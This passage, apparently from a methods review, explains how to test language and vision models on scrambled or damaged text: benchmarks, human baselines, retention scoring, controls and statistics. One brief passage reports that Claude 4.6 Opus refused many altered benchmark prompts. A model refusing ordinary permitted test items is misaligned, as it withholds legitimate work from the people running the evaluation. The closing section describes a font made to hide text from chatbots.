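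Some scrambles form another real word, as when *salt* becomes *slat*. Words like these, which become identical once letter order is ignored, are called collapsing words. Neither a person nor a model can tell from *slat* alone that the word was scrambled, so the item tests the use of context more than the reading of scrambled letters. A program can find such cases by looking up every scramble in a dictionary. It is best to remove them from the main test and, if the use of context is of interest, put them in a separate one.

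Test conditions may differ in more ways than the researcher intends. Yu and colleagues conclude that models, like people, give more weight to the first and last letters of a word than to the inner ones, partly because shuffling all of a word's letters hurt accuracy more than shuffling only the inner ones. But shuffling the whole word also moves more letters, so the position of the letters may not be the cause. The same reasoning would lead to the opposite conclusion from their results on maths problems, where shuffling all the inner letters did more harm than moving the first letter for seven of the eight models. The number of letters moved is a more likely explanation than any special importance of the inner letters. Their comparison of the beginnings and ends of words is fairer because both operations swap two letters.

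### Shared tools and acceptance checks

Because there are so many choices to make, two studies that both report results on "typos" may have tested quite different text. To address this, *perturber* (Tran, 2026) offers a shared catalogue of 68 perturbations in 11 families. The free tool, from October 2026, applies one perturbation at a time. The user supplies the text, the name of a perturbation, its settings and a seed, and gets the altered text back. To combine perturbations, the user runs the output of one through another, and the order can affect the result.

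Most entries in the catalogue are fixed procedures, such as adding typing errors, dropping vowels or replacing letters with look-alikes. Tran ran these 20 times with each of five seeds, and the same seed always gave identical output. Other entries use a language model to paraphrase the text, so their output can vary between runs.

The tool's word and character families have no operation that shuffles a word's inner letters. The closest operation imitates real typing mistakes, including swapped letters, keyboard slips and missing spaces. Researchers who want scrambled words would have to add their own operation, which the tool allows.

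Tran also used the language model Llama-3.3-70B to judge whether the perturbations preserve meaning. It compared 313 pairs of original and altered texts, all made from only six inputs. It judged the meaning to be the same in every pair with altered layout and in 74% of those with word-level changes. It gave low ratings to character-level changes, which Tran expected because these deliberately disrupt the surface of the text while a reader can still recover the meaning. This explanation is plausible, but the check included no human readers. If Tran is right, the judge is unreliable on the kind of text that reading-based tests use.

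Golsefid's framework, from August 2026, adds more checks before a generated text is used. A language model writes the altered maths problems, and a program then confirms that the numbers are still there. For misspelled text, a language model also checks that the altered version still implies the original, and another language-model check confirms that the content and answer are the same. Across all seven families of perturbation, 4,473 of 5,673 candidates (about 79%) passed.

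For most families, including misspellings, the framework measures severity with this formula:

`change = 1 − 2M ÷ T`

*M* is the number of characters that a program can match, in order, between the two texts, and *T* is their combined length. For *relationship* and *relatinioshp*, the program matches `relati`, `o`, `sh` and `p`, so *M* is 10 and *T* is 24. The change is 1 − (2 × 10)/24, or about 0.17, although the scramble ratio is 0.5. Severity figures from different studies are hard to compare unless the studies used the same formula.

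This formula also doesn't measure how hard a word is to read. *Erlationship*, *relatoinship* and *relationshpi* each have one swap of adjacent letters, and all three score about 0.08. But such swaps slowed Rayner's readers far more at the beginning of words than inside them. Golsefid applies the formula to whole problems, but a problem full of beginning swaps would still get about the same score as one full of inner swaps.

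A language model used to screen texts for scrambled-word tests may reject some that people can read easily, because it can't read them itself. The remaining texts will then tend to be ones that language models can handle, so the tested models will look more robust than they are. The screening model may also accept fully shuffled text that hardly anyone could read. Golsefid recommends comparing a sample of the automatic judgements with human ones.

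For scrambled words, an ordinary program can do most of these checks without a language model. It can confirm that each altered word has the same letters in a different order, with the first and last in place, and that no digit has changed. But this only shows that the scrambling followed the rule, so the researcher still has to test the text on human readers to find out whether they can read it.

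### Giving the test to people

Yu and colleagues write that maths and coding tasks in scrambled text are "nearly impossible" for people, but they cite no measurement. Readers who could follow the opening of Julie's problem may doubt the claim, and testing people on the same tasks would settle it.

The participants should do the same task as the model, with the same instructions, including any warning that the text is scrambled. If the model has to answer a maths problem, so should they. Asking them to type out the original words would test something else, since a person can often answer a question without identifying every word in it.

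Participants also mustn't see the clean text first, because *mtinauon* is easy to read for someone who has just read *mountain*. The researcher still needs scores on clean text, or she can't separate the effect of scrambling from the difficulty of the questions. She can divide the participants into two groups and the items into two halves. One group gets the first half clean and the second half scrambled, and the other group gets the reverse. Every item is then scored in both forms without anyone seeing both. Presenting the items in random order prevents the same items from always benefiting from participants' earlier practice with scrambled text.

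Reading time matters as much as accuracy. Given long enough, people can work out a word letter by letter, and a high score then shows that they can solve the text as a puzzle rather than read it. In Rayner's experiment, a test that recorded only accuracy would have missed most of the effect of scrambling. The same people's reading times on the clean items provide the baseline.

Readers need to know how the researcher obtained the human baseline. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities, has requirements that fit reading tests just as well. It requires researchers to report the number of participants, how the testers recruited them, the conditions they worked under, and any differences between the human and AI tests. Researchers must also justify any difference in how they summarise human and model scores. If they have no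 human baseline, they must explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible and give another point of reference.

### Judging and predicting legibility

An easier method is to show people altered words and ask whether they can read them. Seth and colleagues collected 30,320 such judgements on words with look-alike letters. The 150 participants, recruited online, saw two altered versions of a word side by side, with the original hidden. They chose the more legible version, or indicated that both were equally legible or that neither was legible. After each round, the researchers made it harder to choose between the two versions, to collect more cases near the limit of what people can read.

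Three people judged each pair in the test data. All three agreed on 49.1% of pairs, two of three agreed on 43.6%, and all three gave different answers on the remaining 7.3%. That is decent agreement with four possible answers, but it also means that legibility varies from reader to reader. The researchers recruited people online and turned away 686 who failed the first quality check, many of whom seemed to be submitting spam.

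These judgements are weaker evidence than a reading test, because people can be confident and wrong. Someone who sees *ban* will call it legible even if the original was *man*. Seth and colleagues left out words of fewer than four letters for this reason, but longer words can turn into one another too. Seeing two versions of a word may also help people read it, since a letter that is unclear in one can be clear in the other. On the other hand, the words appeared without a sentence around them, which would make many of them easier to read, so the researchers regard their results as a lower bound on legibility in real text.

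They then trained models to predict the judgements. The best one takes an image of the altered word next to the original and produces a score, with anything above zero counting as legible. It reached an F1 of 0.91, a measure that combines the share of words it labelled legible that were correct with the share of all legible words it found. When two versions differed in legibility, in 86% of cases it picked the one that people preferred. Its F1 was 0.96 on words from pairs where all three judges gave the same answer. A model that received only the characters reached 0.89.

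Researchers could use a predictor like this to discard clearly unreadable candidates before paying people to read the rest, but it shouldn't replace those readers. Seth and colleagues only substituted letters, so their data contain no scrambled words like *relatinioshp*. A predictor for scrambled text would need its own set of human judgements.

### How many participants

Suppose ten people try a scrambled item and all ten succeed. It would be a mistake to conclude that everyone can read it. Let *p* be the share of people in the wider population who would succeed. If the ten are a random sample, the chance that all of them succeed is *p*¹⁰. The 95% lower bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

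`p¹⁰ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.74`

If the true share were below 74%, a perfect result from ten people would happen less than 5% of the time. The data are therefore compatible with a quarter of the population being unable to read the item. (A two-sided 95% interval, which allows 2.5% for error at each end, starts lower still, at about 69%.) The bound rises slowly with the number of participants:

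| Participants, all successful | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 30 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |

A single failure makes a large difference in a small group. If nine of ten participants succeed, the lower bound drops to about 61%. With six participants, the number who read the look-alike text in Eger and colleagues' study, the lower bound is about 61% even if everyone succeeds.

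Giving each person more items doesn't make up for having few readers. Ten people who read 100 items each produce 1,000 answers, but if all ten are students at one university, the result may not apply to anyone else. A test of 59 people reading one sentence is also weak evidence about other sentences. The researcher needs a reasonable number of both readers and items. To estimate the uncertainty in an average score, she can repeatedly resample both from her data, with repeats allowed, and see how much the average varies.

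A researcher who removes items that people can't read should use one group of participants to choose the items and another to measure the human baseline. Some items will be kept because a few readers in the first group guessed well, so that group's score on the remaining items will be too high.

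## Running the scrambled-text test and scoring it

After saving the scrambled text and trying it on people, a researcher can give it to a model in two ways. She can ask the model to restore the original, or to do a task that depends on the text, usually answering a question. These two tests of reading scrambled words can give different results. Some models restore the text well but answer questions about it incorrectly, and others answer correctly about text they fail to restore.

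### Restoring the text and answering from it

In *Unnatural Error Correction*, Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2023) describe Scrambled Bench, an early test of language models on heavily scrambled letters. Models had to restore scrambled sentences and also answer questions from scrambled text. The test used both tasks because restoring a sentence is an unusual request, and a model that does it badly may have failed either to read the words or to follow the instruction. Answering questions is routine, so a model that answers correctly from the same text must have extracted some information from it.

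Cao and colleagues gave Flan-T5-XXL, an open Google model, news sentences with the inner letters scrambled. Its attempts to restore them were, on average, slightly further from the originals than the scrambled sentences were. Yet it correctly answered 82.7% of multiple-choice questions about such sentences, compared with 40.8% when random letters replaced the scrambled ones.

The opposite pattern appears in TypoBench, the benchmark that Yu and colleagues built for their 2024 study. Eight models restored scrambled maths problems and, in a separate test, solved them. These are the scores of four:

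| Model | Every letter shuffled: restored | Every letter shuffled: solved | Words reversed: restored | Words reversed: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.8% | 82.7% | 95.3% | 68.3% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 72.8% | 32.8% | 68.1% | 5.8% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 47.8% | 36.0% | 25.1% | 3.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 39.5% | 51.3% | 16.4% | 3.6% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo solved 77% of the clean problems, so it could do the maths. It scored 68.1% at restoring reversed words but solved only 5.8% of the problems with reversed words. The prompts may explain part of the gap. Yu and colleagues told the model to correct the scrambled letters in the restoring task, but only to solve the problem in the maths task. The two percentages may also measure different things, because the paper doesn't specify whether restored text was scored as a whole or word by word. If it was scored word by word, the model may have restored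 about two thirds of the words in a problem, which is often not enough to solve it.

Sometimes one word decides the answer. In a problem from Yu and colleagues, an assistant coach has four dozen bottles of water and her players take 33. With all the letters in each word shuffled, "four dozen" became *rfuo zneod*. GPT-4o correctly worked out that the players took 33 bottles, but it started from 4 bottles instead of 48, declared the problem infeasible and answered 0. A restored version that got only *dozen* wrong would still have scored very well.

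Models seem to do better when they first write out a clean version of the text. Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, inserted invisible characters into maths problems, a different kind of damage from scrambling. Qwen3-30B, an open model from Alibaba, was right 49.6% of the time when it first rewrote the problem and 33% when it didn't. The problems it rewrote may have been easier to read, but telling the model to remove the noise also raised its overall score from 43.4% to 66%. Two testers who use the same scrambled text can therefore get very different scores if only one of them mentions the scrambling in the prompt.

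### Scoring a restored text

Cao and colleagues score restored text by its edit distance from the original. The recovery rate is the share of the damage that the model repaired:

`recovery rate = (edits before − edits after) ÷ edits before`

In *The boy cuold not slove the probelm*, each swapped pair of letters counts as two edits, so the sentence starts six edits from the original. A model that corrects *cuold* and *slove* but leaves *probelm* ends two edits away, and its recovery rate is (6 − 2)/6, or 67%. The paper prints the two terms in the numerator in the wrong order, but its reported scores follow the order used here.

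The rate can be negative even when a model recovers the meaning of a sentence. "The lad was unable to find the answer", for example, is further from the original than the scrambled version is. Small rewordings also lower the rate. When GPT-4o restored a fully shuffled passage about franchising for TypoBench, it turned "it is an assumption that" into "it is a misconception that". The letters of *assumption* can't spell *misconception*, so the model must have relied on what the passage seemed to mean. A program can detect such substitutions by checking that each restored word has the same letters as the scrambled one.

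The recovery rate can also be misleading when there is little to repair. When Cao and colleagues shuffled every word, GPT-4's recovery rate was 95.9%, and it left more than 5 of about 135 errors per sentence. Its rate was only 93.8% when they shuffled a fifth of the words, even though it left fewer than 2 of about 27 errors. Results should therefore include the number of remaining errors as well as the rate.

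### GPT-4 in 2023

For their main test, Cao and colleagues took news items published between 17 March and 4 August 2023. They used 418 sentences for restoring and 346 for questions, having removed 73 whose text didn't contain enough information to answer the question. They left numerals alone. The table gives the results without worked examples in the prompt:

| Model | Restored, inner letters | Restored, every letter | Questions, clean | Questions, inner letters | Questions, every letter | Questions, random letters |
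|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.7% | 95.9% | 97.7% | 95.7% | 93.4% | 62.1% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 90.8% | 77.9% | 97.1% | 93.1% | 81.8% | 52.6% |
| text-davinci-003 | 82.4% | 18.6% | 93.9% | 88.2% | 77.5% | 54.9% |
| Falcon-180B | 82.7% | below 0 | 84.7% | 74.3% | 65.0% | 57.2% |
| Llama-2-70B | 71.3% | below 0 | 88.4% | 80.6% | 67.9% | 57.2% |

The five models performed fairly similarly when the first and last letters stayed in place. Only GPT-4 still performed well when every letter was shuffled, which produces text that few people could read comfortably. The last column is a control in which random letters replace the ones the test would otherwise scramble.

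Instructions again explain some of the low scores. When Cao and colleagues included three worked examples of restoring scrambled text in the prompt, recovery rates on fully shuffled sentences rose from 18.6% to 37.4% for text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, and from below zero to 13.3% for Falcon-180B.

GPT-4's result also held on other material, though less clearly. On maths word problems with five options, GPT-4 scored 66.9% on clean questions and 64.2% on fully shuffled ones. GPT-3.5-turbo fell from 52.8% to 29.9%, not far above the 20% expected from guessing. On dialogues, scores fell more for questions that needed arithmetic than for other kinds, even with GPT-4.

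Cao and colleagues could not determine why GPT-4 did so well, because OpenAI had published so little about it, but they did show that training can matter. They further trained Llama-2-13B, a smaller model, on encyclopedia text in which some words had two adjacent letters swapped to imitate typing mistakes. The model then restored words with scrambled inner letters about as well as a copy trained on fully shuffled words.

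### Eight models on scrambled maths

TypoBench tests a wider range of changes. Yu and colleagues drew on five existing datasets: GSM8K, which consists of school maths problems; BoolQ, which has yes/no questions about a passage; SQuAD, which asks for a phrase from a passage; CommonsenseQA, with five options per question; and MBPP, a set of short programming tasks. They list between 700 and 2,000 sampled items for each dataset and report the average of three runs. These are the GSM8K scores:

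| Model | Clean | Inner letters shuffled | Every letter shuffled | Each word reversed | Word order shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 59.3% | 29.8% | 6.5% | 1.3% | 7.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 86.5% | 73.8% | 30.8% | 2.3% | 37.0% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 87.8% | 78.3% | 36.0% | 3.1% | 39.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.5% | 59.5% | 15.8% | 1.5% | 25.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 97.0% | 88.0% | 51.3% | 3.6% | 54.3% |
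| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 77.0% | 64.0% | 32.8% | 5.8% | 34.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.3% | 79.2% | 45.0% | 25.7% | 41.0% |
| GPT-4o | 91.8% | 89.8% | 82.7% | 68.3% | 56.3% |

Scrambling the inner letters of words halved the smallest model's score but barely affected GPT-4o's. Within the Gemma and Llama families, the larger models lost a smaller share of their scores. A high score on unaltered problems didn't guarantee a small loss, since Llama-3.1-70B beat GPT-4o on those problems but fell far behind it when every letter was out of order.

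Reversal was the hardest letter change for every model, although it loses no information. The comparison with shuffling isn't quite fair, because in the printed examples shuffling leaves words of up to three letters intact, while reversal turns *the* into *eht*. Yu and colleagues don't print a reversed maths problem, so readers can't check whether an amount like $2345 kept its digits in order. If it didn't, the near-zero scores would partly reflect changed numbers in the question.

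The programming results are weaker evidence because Yu and colleagues measured how similar each output was to GPT-4o's output for the clean prompt, not whether the code worked. GPT-4o's clean score is therefore 1.00 by definition. The Gemma models and Llama-3.1-8B have no score because they produced no code in the required format.

### Retention and guessing

Comparing models that start from different clean scores requires some adjustment. The usual one is retention:

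`retention = score on altered text ÷ score on clean text`

Retention is a model's accuracy on scrambled text divided by its accuracy on clean text. On GSM8K with inner letters shuffled, GPT-4o's retention is 89.8/91.8, or 98%, and Gemma-2-2B's is 29.8/59.3, or 50%. Retention works for maths problems because a model that understands nothing will rarely guess the right number, but it is misleading when guessing earns points. On BoolQ's yes/no questions, Gemma-2-2B scored 75.7% on clean passages and 52.7% on reversed ones, a retention of 70%. Random guessing on the reversed passages would score 50% on average, which would still give a retention of 66%.

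The remedy is to subtract a floor, the score a model would get without reading the altered text, from both numbers:

`corrected retention = (altered − floor) ÷ (clean − floor)`

Cao and colleagues use this formula with their random-letter score as the floor. For Gemma-2-2B and a floor of 50%, the formula gives (52.7 − 50)/(75.7 − 50), or about 10%.

| Model and test | Clean | Altered | Floor | Retention | Corrected |
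|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, GSM8K, words reversed | 59.3% | 1.3% | 0% | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B, CommonsenseQA, words reversed | 57.9% | 20.9% | 20% | 36.1% | 2.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B, BoolQ, words reversed | 75.7% | 52.7% | 50% | 69.6% | 10.5% |
| Llama-2-70B, news, every letter shuffled | 88.4% | 67.9% | 57.2% | 76.8% | 34.3% |
| GPT-4, news, every letter shuffled | 97.7% | 93.4% | 62.1% | 95.6% | 87.8% |

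After correction, the smallest Gemma can hardly read reversed text in any of the three datasets, although plain retention makes it seem far better at this in BoolQ than in GSM8K. Even the corrected figure of 10.5% is uncertain, because with 1,200 questions a score of 52.7% has a margin of error of nearly three points either way. The corrected figure could therefore be anywhere from zero to about 21%.

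Guessing also affects TypoBench's broader conclusion that scrambling does more harm when a task needs more complex reasoning. Averaged over all eight models and all eleven ways of reordering the text, retention was 95.6% on BoolQ, 81.7% on CommonsenseQA and 67.8% on GSM8K, the maths dataset. But guessing alone would score about 50%, 20% and 0% on these datasets. After subtracting those amounts from the models' average scores, retention is about 90%, 75% and 69%. GSM8K still comes last, but the gap between it and CommonsenseQA shrinks from 14 points to about 5.

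### Setting the floor

Chance accuracy is the lowest reasonable floor. If 60% of the correct answers in a yes/no test are "yes", a model that always answers "yes" scores 60% without reading anything. TypoBench doesn't report this majority-answer baseline, which can change the result a great deal. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 84.2% to 66% on reversed BoolQ passages. Its corrected retention is 47% with a floor of 50%, but would be 25% with a floor of 60%.

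A model may also be able to answer a question without reading the passage. The BoolQ examples that Yu and colleagues print scramble the passage but leave the question intact. One of the questions is whether a score of 1 is possible in football, which a model can answer if it knows the rules of American football. To measure this effect, the researcher can run a question-only control, which removes the passage and keeps everything else the same, including the scoring. Llama-3.1-8B scored 66% with reversed passages. If it also scored 66% with no passages, the first score would be no evidence of reading. There is reason to suspect something like this, because five of the eight models scored between 65% and 70% on reversed BoolQ passages, but none of the five solved more than 6% of the reversed maths problems.

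The random-letter control keeps the text's length, layout and numerals, so its score includes whatever a model can infer from them. On Scrambled Bench's four-option news questions, where guessing would get 25% right, GPT-4 still got 62.1% with random letters. Most of that must come from the question, the options and general knowledge. Gibberish might also distract a model that would do better with no text, which would make the floor too low. It is more cautious to run both the random-letter and no-text controls and use the higher score as the floor.

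Memorized items are harder to deal with. GSM8K has been public for years, and models may have seen its problems and answers in training. Scrambling leaves numbers intact, so a model could recognize a problem about a $2345 bike and 600 newspapers from its numbers alone and recall that the answer is 155 without reading the scrambled words. This would inflate its retention. If a model instead recognizes only the clean version, its clean score is too high and the loss from scrambling looks too large.

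Cao and colleagues chose recent news because the models of 2023 were unlikely to have seen it. Newer models may have trained on that year's news, so it no longer offers the same protection. For maths, a tester can change the names and numbers in each problem before scrambling it. She can also apply the random-letter control, which leaves only the numbers intact. A model that still solves many of the problems under this control has probably memorized them.

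### Telling a small drop from luck

GPT-4o's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 91.8% to 89.8% when inner letters were shuffled. Yu and colleagues list a sample of 1,200 problems for that dataset, so the drop amounts to 24 problems. To judge whether the drop is more than luck, we need to know how many answers changed in each direction. If scrambling made no difference, a changed answer would be equally likely to go either way. If 30 problems went from right to wrong and 6 from wrong to right, luck alone would produce a split that uneven less than once in 10,000 tests. If 104 went from right to wrong and 80 from wrong to right, the net loss would still be 24, but luck alone would produce a split that uneven about 9% of the time.

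This paired comparison, known as McNemar's test, uses only the problems whose result changed. It requires the answers to each problem in both forms, so it can't be run from the TypoBench paper, which gives only average scores. If the researcher has scrambled each problem with several seeds, she should average the results for each problem first, because scrambling 400 problems three times still gives only 400 independent problems.

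Paired tests would be especially useful for scores that rise. On BoolQ, GPT-4o scored 91.3% on clean passages and at least as high with each of the eleven changes, reaching 93.5% with the last two letters of each word swapped. Yu and colleagues suggest that small changes to a prompt may help with simple problems. But all eleven comparisons use the same clean score, so if the clean runs were a little unlucky, every change would look like a gain. On CommonsenseQA, Gemma-2-2B appears to improve from 57.9% to 59.5% when the sentences are out of order, but another table in the same paper gives the model's clean score as 59.7%.

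### First, last and inner letters

Yu and colleagues conclude that for models, as for people, the first letter of a word matters most, then the last, and then the inner ones. Their evidence on inner letters is weak because their inner scramble moves many more letters than their swaps at the beginning and end.

The comparison between beginning and end is fairer. All eight models did worse with swaps at the beginning on GSM8K and CommonsenseQA, and five did on BoolQ. But on SQuAD, five of the eight did worse with swaps at the end, including Gemma-2-9B, which scored 76.6% with beginning swaps and 71% with end swaps. SQuAD requires an exact phrase from the passage, so a model that copies a misspelled word loses the point, which may obscure how well it read the passage. Across GSM8K, BoolQ and CommonsenseQA, deleting a letter at the beginning did more harm than deleting one at the end in 83.3%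 of comparisons. For insertions, the figure was 54.2%, close to chance.

A better test of all three positions comes from Cao and colleagues. They scrambled the same words in four ways, always keeping exactly two letters in place:

- the first and the last
- the first and a random other letter
- the last and a random other letter
- two random letters

In most of the tests, the five strongest models did best in the first condition and worse in each later condition on the list. This pattern did not hold for questions about the news, where the differences were small.

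The second and third conditions are mirror images, so the advantage of the first letter over the last is convincing here. The advantage of the outer letters over the inner ones is less certain, because keeping the first and last letters in place also confines the others to the inside of the word. When two random letters stay in place instead, the others can move from one end to the other. This increases the average distance letters move by about 29% in an eight-letter word, and longer moves make words harder for people to read too. The ranking agrees with Rayner's reading speeds, where swaps slowed readers most at the beginning of words and least inside them, but part of the gap in models may come from how far the letters moved.

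### Scrambled word order

Testers can also keep every word intact and change the word order. Of all the changes tested on GSM8K, shuffling the words within sentences was the hardest for GPT-4o. It solved only 56.3% of those problems, compared with 82.7% when every letter was shuffled within words. It solved 72.5% with the words in reverse order and 85% when only neighbouring words were swapped.

A model may answer a shuffled problem incorrectly because the shuffling removed information needed to solve it. "Ann has 3 apples and Tom has 5" contains the same words as "Tom has 3 apples and Ann has 5", so nobody can tell from the shuffled version who has more. Reversing the words preserves this information, because the reader can restore the original order. A person would have to attempt the shuffled problems to find out how many are still solvable.

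On BoolQ, GPT-4o scored 92% with shuffled words, slightly above its clean score. Shuffling sentences also made almost no difference on BoolQ, but it lowered GPT-4o's GSM8K score to 82.8%. Many yes/no questions can be answered from a few key words, while a maths problem often depends on which number goes with which person and what happened first.

In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) shuffled the words in GLUE, then a standard collection of language-understanding tests. Between 75% and 90% of the BERT-based classifiers' correct answers stayed the same. The classifiers relied on superficial cues, such as emotional words in a review or words that two sentences had in common. Cao and colleagues cite two 2021 papers by Koustuv Sinha and colleagues for the related finding that shuffling words often doesn't change a model's judgement of whether one sentence follows from another.

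Pham and colleagues took these results as evidence of a fault in the tests, many of which can be passed without understanding the sentence, though the results could also be read as a sign of resilience. Training that made the models attend to word order improved their scores on most GLUE tasks. Al-Negheimish, Madhyastha and Russo (2023), in *Towards preserving word order importance through Forced Invalidation*, trained models to label shuffled text as invalid, which made them considerably more sensitive to word order.

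A related claim was that models barely need word order even in training, because some trained on shuffled sentences still did well on GLUE. In *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022) found that earlier researchers had mistakenly shuffled whole words before the tokenizer split them, so the pieces of a longer word stayed together and in order. Models trained this way retained information about normal word order. Ravishankar and colleagues also found that many tasks outside GLUE require word order.

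People also overlook some changes in word order. In 2018, the psychologists Jonathan Mirault, Joshua Snell and Jonathan Grainger described a transposed-word effect, similar to the transposed-letter effect but with whole words. Participants had to decide quickly whether a string of words was a grammatical sentence. They were slower and made more mistakes with *The white was cat big*, which becomes a sentence if two words are swapped, than with *The white was cat slowly*, which doesn't. The closest condition in TypoBench swaps neighbouring words. But answering a question about a text is a different task from judging its grammar, so the results can't be compared directly.

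### Models from 2025 and 2026

The models in both benchmarks are now old, and comparable scores for newer ones are scarce. *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that many models keep "notable performance" even when the letters in nearly every word are shuffled so much that people can hardly read the text.

*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses milder changes. One swaps two adjacent letters in 5% to 30% of words, and another replaces a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard. A third adds fillers such as "um", which make the prompt longer but leave the original words intact. Comparing the three helps separate the effect of damaged words from the effect of a longer prompt.

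The largest recent test covers reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) alters problems from the AIME, a difficult American school maths competition, in 13 ways. One reverses the letters of each word, another the order of the words and a third the order of the sentences. Others weave two problems together or write the text in a zigzag across a grid. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro remained accurate under most of the changes. The accuracy of the five open models fell further, by up to 54% on average across the changes and by up to 100% on some of them.

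These figures measure whether a model can carry out a known procedure and still do the maths, not how well it reads scrambled words. None of the 13 changes shuffles letters at random, and Golikov and colleagues explained each rule in the prompt and told the model to decode the text before solving the problem. A reader of the scrambled-word email gets no such instructions. Golikov and colleagues call the decoding trivial for a person with pen and paper, but decoding that way isn't reading in the usual sense either.

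Running the test raised two further problems. First, Claude 4.6 Opus refused many of the altered prompts. A refusal earns no points, but it isn't evidence that the model couldn't read the text, so testers should count refusals separately from wrong answers. Second, competition problems contain mathematical markup with backslashes, and reversing it can produce `\b`, which some software treats as a backspace, deleting the preceding character. Golikov and colleagues put a space after such backslashes in both the altered and the clean versions.

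### Extra tokens and time

Scrambling also makes a test use more tokens and take longer to run. On BoolQ with inner letters shuffled, Yu and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-Turbo received 46.5% more prompt tokens and took 18% longer to respond. Both increased for every model they tested. Yu and colleagues compare this with human readers, who make more and longer fixations on scrambled text.

The comparison is weak for prompt tokens. The tokenizer splits *relatinioshp* into more pieces than *relationship* before the model has processed anything, so the number of pieces reflects how rare the string is and would be the same whether or not the model could read it. Response time is a little more informative, but it also depends on the lengths of the prompt and answer and how busy the provider's servers are.

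The tokens a model writes are a better measure of its effort. A reasoning model may restore the text word by word and check doubtful words before starting on the problem, which lengthens its working. Testers should report these tokens separately from those in the prompt, and compare them with what the same model writes for the clean version of each item. They should also choose the token limit carefully. Golikov and colleagues allowed 32,000 tokens per answer and counted any answer that reached the limit as wrong. A model that decodes the text correctly but slowly can therefore lose points for running out of tokens, and without a count of unfinished answers, readers can't tell it from a model that misread the problem.

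## Testing models that read text from images

A vision-language model receives the shapes of letters, so a tester can blur them, cut them in half or print one word on top of another, which is impossible with tokens. Image tests are therefore closer to human reading than text tests are.

Models that read text from images are still some way from reading as people do. The model's vision encoder, which processes images, cuts the picture into small square patches and computes a representation for each one. The language part of the model then receives these representations much as it would receive tokens. A person's eye moves across the page and sees only a few letters sharply at a time. The person can also lean in, step back or squint, while the model usually gets one picture at one size.

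A model can also transcribe a picture correctly by guessing. In *Reading or Guessing?*, Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026) compared five vision-language models with traditional text-recognition programs on printed editions in Ancient Greek and Arabic. When they altered characters on the page, all five models strayed further from the displayed text than the traditional programs did. Writing the most likely word instead of the displayed one leads to errors on that test, but it could help with a picture of scrambled words, where the most likely word is usually the right answer.

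### Cut idioms and overlaid words

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Visible Yet Unreadable*, tested nine vision-language models on two kinds of damaged text. For Chinese, they cut the characters of 100 four-character idioms horizontally, vertically or diagonally, and joined part of one character to part of another. For English, they printed the last four letters of 100 eight-letter words in green over the first four in red, so that *hardware* became *ware* on top of *hard*.

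Ten native speakers scored 100%. No model got more than 5.2% of the idioms exactly right, and GPT-5 did best on the English words, with 20%. Some answers were partly right. Qwen2-VL-7B, a small open model, got no idiom right but had an average similarity score of 24.4%. One correct character in a four-character answer scores 25% on that measure, so the model was probably getting about one character per idiom. Difficulty also varied a lot between the English words. Nine models tried each word with two prompts, and the reported rates imply that they recognised *keyboard* in 10 of the 18 attempts and *hardware* in none.

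The gap between people and models is very large, but several faults in the design make its exact size doubtful. The more detailed English prompt describes each half of the word as "diagonally fused together", but the pictures have no diagonal cut, only two overlapping halves in different colours. Models still did better with this prompt than with the basic one, perhaps because it also specifies that the answer is an eight-letter English word, but nobody knows how they would have done with an accurate description.

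Both English prompts also end with "Answer with just the word, no explanation or thinking." A person might first pick out *hard*, then look for the green letters, then combine the two. This instruction discourages a model from writing out the same steps.

Zhang and colleagues write that the models are near-perfect on clean text, but they report no clean scores for these idioms and words. The missing scores matter most for the two LLaVA models, whose similarity scores on the idioms were below 1% with every prompt. These two models may be unable to read Chinese at all, in which case cutting up the characters made no difference.

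Some of the percentages don't fit the described experiment either. One pass over 100 idioms can only give whole percentages, and an average of two passes, which the paper's checklist mentions, can only give whole or half ones. But the reported scores include 0.2%, 0.3%, 0.7%, 0.8% and 5.2%. These could be rounded percentages of 600 answers, for example if each idiom appeared with all three cuts in both passes, but the paper doesn't describe this. The paper also says it will report confidence intervals and a breakdown of errors for the human readers, but it gives only a figure of 100%, and elsewhere it calls their accuracy "near-perfect".

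The paper discloses that GPT-5 helped draft the text and that an AI coding tool helped run the experiments. A*STAR's *Spotlight Paper at Agents4Science 2025*, a notice from the Singapore research agency where the two lead researchers had worked, describes the conference as one with AI systems as primary authors and reviewers. The paper was one of 11 that the conference singled out. Agents4Science's *Code Audit Report* found that the submitted code could make the pictures but not query the models or calculate the scores, so nobody can reproduce the results from it. The preprint repository's administrators have since withdrawn Zhang and colleagues' paper, in a version dated 1 December 2025. The measurements are best treated as provisional, although the withdrawal alone doesn't show that they are wrong.

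The Chinese result has some independent support. In *Position*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2025) included 40 glyphs, each fused from several Chinese characters, in a set of visual puzzles. None of the 15 models they tested read more than one glyph (2.5%) at the first attempt. With 32 attempts at each glyph, the best models read only two (5%).

### Sharp letters over soft ones

DecoyBench, a test from September 2026, gives better evidence about overlapping letters. It uses Decoy Font, which the font designer and AI researcher Eric Lu made to hide writing from chatbots. The font puts two letters in each position, one as a thin, crisp outline and the other as soft, dark shading. In one picture, the outlines spell SORRY ROBOT and the shading spells HAPPY HUMAN. According to Dezeen's *Decoy Font by Mixfont* (2026), people can switch between the two messages by squinting or changing their distance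 from the screen, and they usually see the shaded letters more vividly.

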